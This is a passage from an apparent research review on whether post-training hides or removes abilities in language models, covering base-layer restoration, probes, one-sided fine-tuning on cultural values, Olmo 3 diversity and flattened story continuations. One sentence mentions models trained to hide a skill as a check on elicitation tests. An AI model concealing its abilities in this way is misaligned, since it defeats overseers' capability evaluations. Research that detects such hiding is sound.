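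The paper attributes the reversal to the removal of recognisable AI habits, such as a high density of clichés. If so, fine-tuning may have revealed a skill that the model's reliance on stock phrases had hidden. But the model may instead have learned the style from the author's complete works, which can run to hundreds of thousands of words and supply the author's vocabulary, rhythm and favourite subjects.

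The model probably improved both by losing its AI habits and by learning the author's style from the books. To help separate these effects, a researcher could fine-tune the model on one author's books and test it on another author's style. If quality improved just as much, losing the AI habits would be the likelier explanation. If the model became faithful only to the author it had trained on, it had probably learned that style from the books. Neither result would show that the model had a wide range, since a model trained on a single author could write well in that style and still repeat itself as much as before.

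Researchers can check the accuracy of retraining tests on models they have trained to hide a skill, because they already know the models have it.

### Putting base-model layers back

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. A base model and its aligned version have the same arrangement of layers, so researchers can replace some of the aligned model's layers with the base model's. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) call this selective layer restoration in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*.

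To choose the layers, the researchers prompted the model for a random number or letter within a range, such as a whole number from 0 to 5. The quality score was the total probability of the allowed answers, and the diversity score was the entropy of the distribution among them. The researchers tried runs of neighbouring layers and selected the run that gave the most diversity while keeping at least 90% of the aligned model's quality score. For Llama 3.1 8B, they restored six middle layers out of 32.

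They then tested the resulting hybrids of Llama, Qwen and Gemma on the poem, story and joke tasks used for Verbalized Sampling. On average, diversity rose by 42.5% and judged quality fell by 2.1%. Averaging all the weights of the base and aligned models did worse, raising diversity by 27.3% and lowering quality by 6.0%. On questions with many right answers, layer restoration increased coverage by 169.5% and reduced the share of correct answers by 1.8%. These percentages are relative to the aligned models' scores, so they don't show how much the method narrowed the gap with the base models.

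On the questions with many right answers, restoring the same number of bottom layers changed little, and restoring that many top layers lowered accuracy, most of all in Qwen. The effects of post-training on variety therefore seem partly concentrated in certain layers.

The researchers also used Verbalized Sampling on the same questions, asking for four answers with probabilities in each prompt. The hybrids still gave more varied correct answers than the ordinary aligned models, so Verbalized Sampling alone had not brought out all the variety that the base layers could add. The researchers didn't test layer restoration with Verbalized Sampling on poems or stories, and all their models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

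The experiment helps locate the change that post-training made, but it doesn't show whether that change hid this variety or overwrote it. The restored layers come from a model that had the variety, so it may have come from them rather than from anything the aligned models had kept.

The hybrid models provide some evidence about the layers that the researchers left unchanged. The Llama hybrid kept the aligned weights in 26 of its 32 layers, yet it wrote more varied text of nearly the same quality. Post-training had evidently left those layers able to handle the wider range. If a hybrid needed almost all of the base model's layers to recover its variety, that would suggest a more widespread loss.

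A stronger test would change the same middle layers without using anything from the base model, such as by adding random changes of a similar size or reducing those layers' influence on the rest of the model. If good, varied answers appeared, the ability to produce them must already have been in the aligned model. If only the base model's weights produced such answers, the aligned model might lack that ability, although random changes could also fail because they damaged the layers.

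### Reading internal activity

Researchers can also look for missing responses in a model's internal activity, often with a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact from that activity. If a probe could detect that an unusual joke was a candidate even when an aligned model always output the mugging joke, that would suggest suppression. If no probe did better than chance, the model might lack the wider range of responses, or it might represent that range in a form the probes couldn't read.

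In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) used probes to study opinions rather than creative writing. They compared language models with surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. For sensitive questions, the probes had to predict how a country's answers differed from the average answer to the same question. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

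R² was between 0.06 and 0.14 in layers 2 and 3 but negative in layers 28 to 32. Zahraei and colleagues interpret this to mean that early layers encode cultural differences and later layers reverse the signal. They consider it consistent with alignment training working against knowledge the model still has.

The evidence for this is thin. Even the best early probe explains only 14% of the variation. A negative R² may only mean that the probe learned a pattern in its training data that didn't hold for new data. It doesn't establish a reversal, because a probe trained on a reversed signal could learn to flip it back and predict well. The researchers also ran the probes only on aligned models. If base models showed the same decline in later layers, alignment couldn't be the cause. Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that without this comparison the link to alignment is only suggestive.

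The early signal may not be cultural knowledge. Many of the study's prompts named a country, and the activity in layers 2 and 3 could contain little more than that name. The probe was trained on survey results, so the knowledge of which countries tend to give higher or lower answers could be in the probe rather than in the model.

A probe may also decode information that the model doesn't use. Each layer of a language model responds to some patterns in the activity it receives and ignores others, so a probe can pick up a pattern that no later layer uses, or one that affects the model's grammar but not its choice of joke.

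A probe for creative range would therefore need controls. A researcher could train a probe on a base model to predict whether a joke will be about office life or talking beans before the model starts writing it, then use the same probe on the aligned model. Running the probe on a model that never learned such jokes would show how much it could predict from the prompt alone.

If the probe found a signal specific to the aligned model, the researcher could strengthen the corresponding pattern and see what the model wrote. If it wrote good jokes about office life, which it otherwise never did, that would be strong evidence of suppression. The added pattern might supply the theme, as a hint in a prompt would, but it would be unlikely to supply each joke's setup and punchline. If the model only repeated the word "office" or produced nonsense, the probe would have found a trace of the subject but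 not the ability to joke about it.

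## Evidence that training removes ability as well as changing the default

Most of the experiments so far used finished models, which developers had trained toward many goals at once. Researchers can see more clearly how an ability declines if they train a model toward one kind of answer themselves and keep testing it for the other. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) did this with cultural values in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They distinguish default collapse, in which a model nearly always takes one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify one, from steerability loss, in which it stops following explicit instructions to take another.

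### Training a model toward one side

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two possible actions each. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question belongs to one of six dimensions on which national cultures differ, such as individualism versus collectivism. Both actions in each question are reasonable, so a model has no obvious reason to refuse to choose either one on request.

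For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model toward each side, for a total of 12 training runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. GPT-4.1 mini was already aligned, so the experiment measures the effect of further training on that model. For testing, they held back every question about work or family and a third of the remaining questions.

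To measure steerability, they stated one side of a question as a principle and told the model to answer according to it. They counted the question as a success only if the model followed this instruction for both sides.

Within a small fraction of the first pass through the SFT data, all three models chose the trained side's answer by default on nearly every test question. Steerability then declined. In Llama-3.1, it fell from 88% to 27% after 48 updates, about a tenth of a pass, and to 0.9% by the end of the third pass. The results for work and family were almost the same, although the models had never trained on those subjects.

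A model can develop a narrow default and remain steerable. In DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini, the default became almost completely one-sided at every strength of the KL penalty. The model still followed both instructions on more than 80% of questions with a strong penalty (β = 2), but on fewer than 25% with a much weaker one (β = 0.05).

Disagreement among raters did little to prevent default collapse. When a quarter of the preference labels in RLHF favoured the opposing side, Llama-3.1 trained under the weakest penalty still chose the majority's side on 93% of questions. This was about the same as with unanimous labels, because the reward model had learned to favour the majority's answer almost every time. When 45% of the labels favoured the opposing side, Llama-3.1 chose the majority's side on 70% of questions.

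The multiple-choice test exaggerates how much steerability the models lost. Dierking and colleagues also removed the two options, let the models answer in their own words and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When Llama-3.1 was told to take the side opposed to its training, its average score for agreement with that side fell from 6.28 before training to 4.89 after 1,314 updates. By then it followed both multiple-choice instructions on only 0.7% of questions, but its free answers still leaned, on average, toward the side it had been told to take.

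### Whether the models can't or won't

A model that does not follow an instruction to take the opposing side may no longer be able to identify which answer fits that side, or it may be able to identify the answer and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To distinguish them, they described one side and asked the model which of the two answers expressed it. The model had to choose correctly for both sides.

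In Llama-3.1, recognition fell from 76% to 11% over the same training. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. On a smaller number of them, the model recognised both answers but didn't follow both instructions. The researchers conclude that the loss of steerability is mainly a "can't" failure.

However, a strong habit could produce the same scores. A model that has learned to pick the individualist answer to every question of this kind may also pick it when asked which answer is collectivist, and so fail the test without having forgotten what collectivism is. The free answers suggest that habit is at least part of the explanation, since a model that did not understand the opposing side could hardly argue for it.

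Steering also doesn't require recognition, as this test measures it. Before training, Llama-3.1 followed both instructions on 88% of questions and recognised both answers on 76%, so on at least 12% of questions it followed both instructions but failed the recognition test. Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with political questions from Pew surveys, using the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans as the two sides. If steering depended on recognition, the two should have risen or fallen together, but one-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31% and raised recognition from 13% to 33%.

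### Restoring the other side

Dierking and colleagues then took the Llama-3.1 models that had lost their steerability and trained them only on recognition questions. None of the new examples included an instruction to take a side. The table shows average results on the test questions across the 12 runs.

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
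| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Free answers: agreement with the requested side, out of 7 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

Recognition and steerability both passed 90% after what the researchers describe as a small number of updates. In 10 of the 12 runs, the model still chose the trained side by default on at least 92% of questions, but in one run it did so on only 35%.

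Of the four states a capability can be in, this is closest to restorable. The multiple-choice prompts no longer brought out the opposing side, but more training soon did, so by the definition used here the ability was suppressed rather than absent. In free answers, prompts could still partly bring it out. A researcher who tested only multiple-choice prompts would have concluded that the ability was gone.

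Steerability returned quickly and spread to new subjects, which suggests that recognition training restored an existing ability rather than teaching a new one. After this training, the models followed both instructions on 94% of the work questions and 93% of the family questions, although neither subject appeared in the training examples.

But recognition training was similar to steering, the skill it restored. The recognition and steering prompts were identical except for the task, as Dierking and colleagues point out, so the models may have transferred what they learned to steering. In half of the recognition examples, the right answer was also the opposing side's sentence. The training therefore rewarded the models for giving such sentences whenever the prompt described that side, which is most of what steering requires.

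The Pew experiment gives another reason to suspect that recognition training taught the model some new ability. It raised steerability on the political questions to 66%, from 46% before any of this training, so at least 20 points of the gain can't be recovery of what one-sided training had removed. Estimating how much of the recovery in the main experiment was also new learning would require giving the same recognition training to a model that had never been steerable.

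Picking the collectivist answer from two supplied ones is also far easier than writing a bitter poem, because the model doesn't have to compose the answer. A similar experiment could train a model to write only cheerful poems, confirm that it no longer wrote bitter ones on request, and then train it only to label poems as "cheerful" or "bitter". If it began to write good bitter poems again, the labelling training could have supplied few of the words, and the case for suppression would be stronger than it is for cultural values.

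### Following Olmo 3 through training

The training in that experiment was deliberately one-sided, whereas Karouzos and colleagues studied the training that developers actually use, in 13 versions of the 7B Olmo 3 model. One is the base model, three come from training a reasoning model called Think, three from training an ordinary assistant called Instruct, and six from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The researchers gave each version 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, math problems and programs, and sampled 16 answers to every prompt.

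The table shows the share of the base model's embedding diversity that was left after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended up with similar diversity, but their diversity fell at different stages of training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the training examples. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated the answers in Think's SFT data, while Instruct's data came from a wider range of sources. If this explanation is right, much of Think's loss of diversity comes from imitating two models whose own outputs vary little.

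Instruct's SFT started from Think after SFT, when only 38% of the base model's diversity was left, and raised the figure to 62%. Retraining brought back about 40% of the diversity that the first round of SFT had removed. This isn't good evidence that the variety had survived in the weights, because Instruct's SFT used about 2.2 million examples, more than enough to teach new ways of answering. Some of the regained variety was also poor. In one set of news summaries, diversity rose from 0.083 to 0.223, but the share of summaries that a judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 97% to 20%.

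The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, and practically all of it on stories, even though Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty. But their stories were no better than the base model's, since a judge preferred them in only about half of the comparisons. The training mostly rewarded tasks such as math, code and following instructions, so little in it would have changed how the models wrote fiction. This result shows that reinforcement learning can preserve creative range, but not that it can improve the writing without narrowing that range.

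Think and Instruct both ended with about 2.6 effective stories, down from the base model's 6.9, though a judge strongly preferred their writing. Most of the drop happened during SFT, which left Think with 2.9 effective stories and Instruct with 3.2. Measured by embedding diversity, SFT accounts for 88% of Think's total loss on stories and 78% of Instruct's. As with Tülu's poems, typicality bias in preference data can't have caused the loss during SFT.

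### Errors removed and alternatives lost

A model that stops giving wrong answers becomes less varied without losing anything useful. To measure how much of the drop in diversity came from this, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with answers that a program can check. They calculated diversity over all the answers, then over only the correct ones. The part of the drop that remains among correct answers is a narrowing that the removal of wrong answers can't explain.

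They report that genuine narrowing made up 83% of the drop on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. The share was 57% to 64% on the math tasks, 38% on MBPP (a set of short programming problems), and less than 10% on HumanEval (another programming test).

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the diversity scores in the same paper. The scores for the base model and the final Think model are below.

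| | Base model | Think | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all answers | 0.349 | 0.196 | 0.153 |
| IFEval, correct answers | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| MBPP, all answers | 0.291 | 0.089 | 0.202 |
| MBPP, correct answers | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.132 |

Dividing the drops gives 95% for IFEval and 65% for MBPP, while Instruct's scores give 91% and 62%. The researchers may have averaged over the models differently. The exact shares are uncertain, but IFEval shows more genuine narrowing than MBPP either way.

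The comparison is also uneven because diversity among correct answers can only be measured on prompts that a model answers correctly at least twice. The base model fails more often, so its diversity is measured on fewer and probably easier prompts. Easier problems may have fewer or more distinct solutions, so the direction of the error could vary between tasks.

Even so, the results help explain why researchers disagree about whether the lost variety was worth having. Lake and colleagues' view that post-training mostly removes poor content fits the HumanEval results well but the IFEval results badly. Stories have no answer key, so Karouzos and colleagues couldn't separate the loss of good stories from the loss of poor ones in the same way. The judge strongly preferred the aligned models' stories, which suggests that the base model wrote many poor ones but doesn't show how many different good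 ones were also lost.

### Switching off the reasoning step

Karouzos and colleagues claim that the collapse can't be addressed at inference alone. They base this on a test in which they stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, which they report didn't recover diversity in any task. But their scores for the final Think model include clear exceptions.

| Task | Base model's diversity | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Share of the gap closed | Judged win rate, with → without reasoning |
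|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 84% | 38% → 13% |
| News summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 69% | 98% → 50% |
| News summaries, XSum | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 21% | 96% → 74% |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 13% | 97% → 93% |

The win rates compare summaries with reference summaries and stories with the base model's stories. The summaries became much more varied but much worse, so most of their extra variety was probably not worth recovering. The stories support the hidden-range view better, because they gained a little variety and lost only a little quality. The researchers note this gain and suggest that writing out a plan may impose a template on the story, but the effective number of stories rose only from 2.6 to 2.8.

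The experiment supports the conclusion that the reasoning step isn't the main cause of Think's uniform output. It doesn't support the broader claim about every change at inference, because the researchers didn't test any prompts designed for variety, such as Verbalized Sampling.

Karouzos and colleagues also say that the collapse is in the model's weights. All default behaviour is in the weights, so this doesn't mean the collapse is permanent. Another prompt may draw more variety from the same weights. A direct test would be to ask the final Olmo 3 models for lists of stories, with and without probabilities, and compare the effective number of stories with the base model's 6.9. A judge would also have to score the stories' quality.

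### A change in the most likely answer

If post-training only sharpened the base model's probabilities, the most likely answers would stay the same and the others would become rarer. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this with predictions of human behaviour. They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability that each model gave to what people did. In one experiment, participants saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real words and another for invented ones.

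Post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models predicted people's responses worse than their base models did in almost every comparison. On average, instruction training worsened predictions by 0.11 standard deviations and reasoning training by 0.14, both below the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call a small effect. But in the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-trained models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people.

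Sharpening alone could worsen these predictions, because people's responses vary and a sharpened model is overconfident. But it wouldn't change how often the model's top choice matches what a person did. Suppose 60% of people press E in a task and 40% press R. The table compares a base model that predicts these proportions exactly with two possible results of post-training. The loss is the average negative natural log of the probability the model gave to each person's response, so lower is better.

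| Model | Probability of E | Probability of R | Top choice matches a person | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Sharpened, same favourite | 90% | 10% | 60% | 0.98 |
| Different favourite | 40% | 60% | 40% | 0.75 |

Loss rises whether post-training only sharpens a model's probabilities or also changes its top choices, but accuracy falls only if the top choices change. Binz and colleagues report that the post-trained models were less accurate than the base models, so post-training must have changed some of the models' top choices.

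This agrees with Janus's finding that the favourite random number changed, and with Yue and colleagues' finding that a higher temperature didn't restore a trained model's performance. In all three cases, flattening the probabilities can't bring back the original distribution. That rules out the simplest version of the hidden-range claim, in which the aligned model keeps the base model's ranking of answers and only sharpens the probabilities.

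A changed ranking doesn't prove that an ability is gone. Developers train models to avoid the mistakes people make in reasoning tasks, so the aligned models may now give the right answer by default but still be able to imitate the wrong one. The largest gaps were indeed in experiments on reasoning and language.

Binz and colleagues tried one way to recover the ability by prompting, which was to add details about each participant, such as age, nationality and education. This hardly changed the predictions of either base or instruction-trained models. Because the details didn't help the base models, their failure to help the instruction-trained models isn't evidence that post-training removed anything.

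They also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of experiments about 3.5 times smaller. It predicted people better by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, even on new tasks. Further training can therefore make a model more human-like, but Centaur was trained on data from roughly 60,000 participants, which is far too much to test whether the ability was already there.

### Flatter continuations of human stories

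For fiction, the closest evidence comes from *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR versions of the 32B Olmo model. It gave the models the first 40% to 90% of human stories and compared their continuations with the original endings. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 written in guided workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish.

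One measure is how evenly a story moves from subject to subject. The researchers calculate the distance between the embeddings of each sentence and the next, then divide the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. A story with distances of 2, 2, 2 and 2 scores 0, while one with distances of 1, 1, 1 and 5 scores about 0.87 because it stays with a subject and then jumps. The distances in real stories vary less than in the second example, so real stories score much lower than 0.87.

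The human endings of the *New Yorker* stories had an average unevenness of about 0.105. The base model's continuations were 8% below this, and the gap grew to 15% after SFT and 22% by the end of post-training, so more than a third of the final gap was already present in the base model. Post-training reduced unevenness by about 15% from the base model's level, a modest change compared with the loss of variety between Olmo 3's stories.

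Emotion also became flatter, with sentences that a classifier labelled as surprise, curiosity or conflict becoming less common and neutral ones more common. The effect was strongest for the *New Yorker* stories. Their human-written endings had the most of these emotions, in 41% of sentences compared with 23% on StoryStar.

The result for style is the most relevant to creative range. Human stories from the three sources differ clearly in style, but Li and colleagues found that these differences shrank by more than 90% in the final model's continuations, so it continued a *New Yorker* story in much the same style as one from a public website.

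This test is more demanding than an ordinary request for a story because the prompt already contains a long sample of the style to continue. A model that only had a default style for vague requests should have adapted better when given up to nine tenths of a story. The failure therefore resembles a loss of steerability, although the prompt only provided an example and didn't explicitly instruct the model to match the author.

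Some of the drop may come from the format of the request. The base model received only the beginning of the story, whereas the other versions received it inside a chat prompt with an instruction to continue. Li and colleagues therefore treat the change from the base model to SFT as the combined effect of training and format. Format can have such an effect, since "Sure! Happy to help." alone narrowed base models' metaphors about time. It can't explain the changes after SFT, because the SFT model and all later versions received the same format.

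A different prompt might still recover the missing range of styles. A researcher could tell the final model to keep the author's rhythm and diction, or ask for five continuations that differ in mood, and check whether the differences between *New Yorker* and StoryStar endings returned. If they didn't, the researcher could train the model on a few hundred examples from one source and check whether it also regained the styles of the others.
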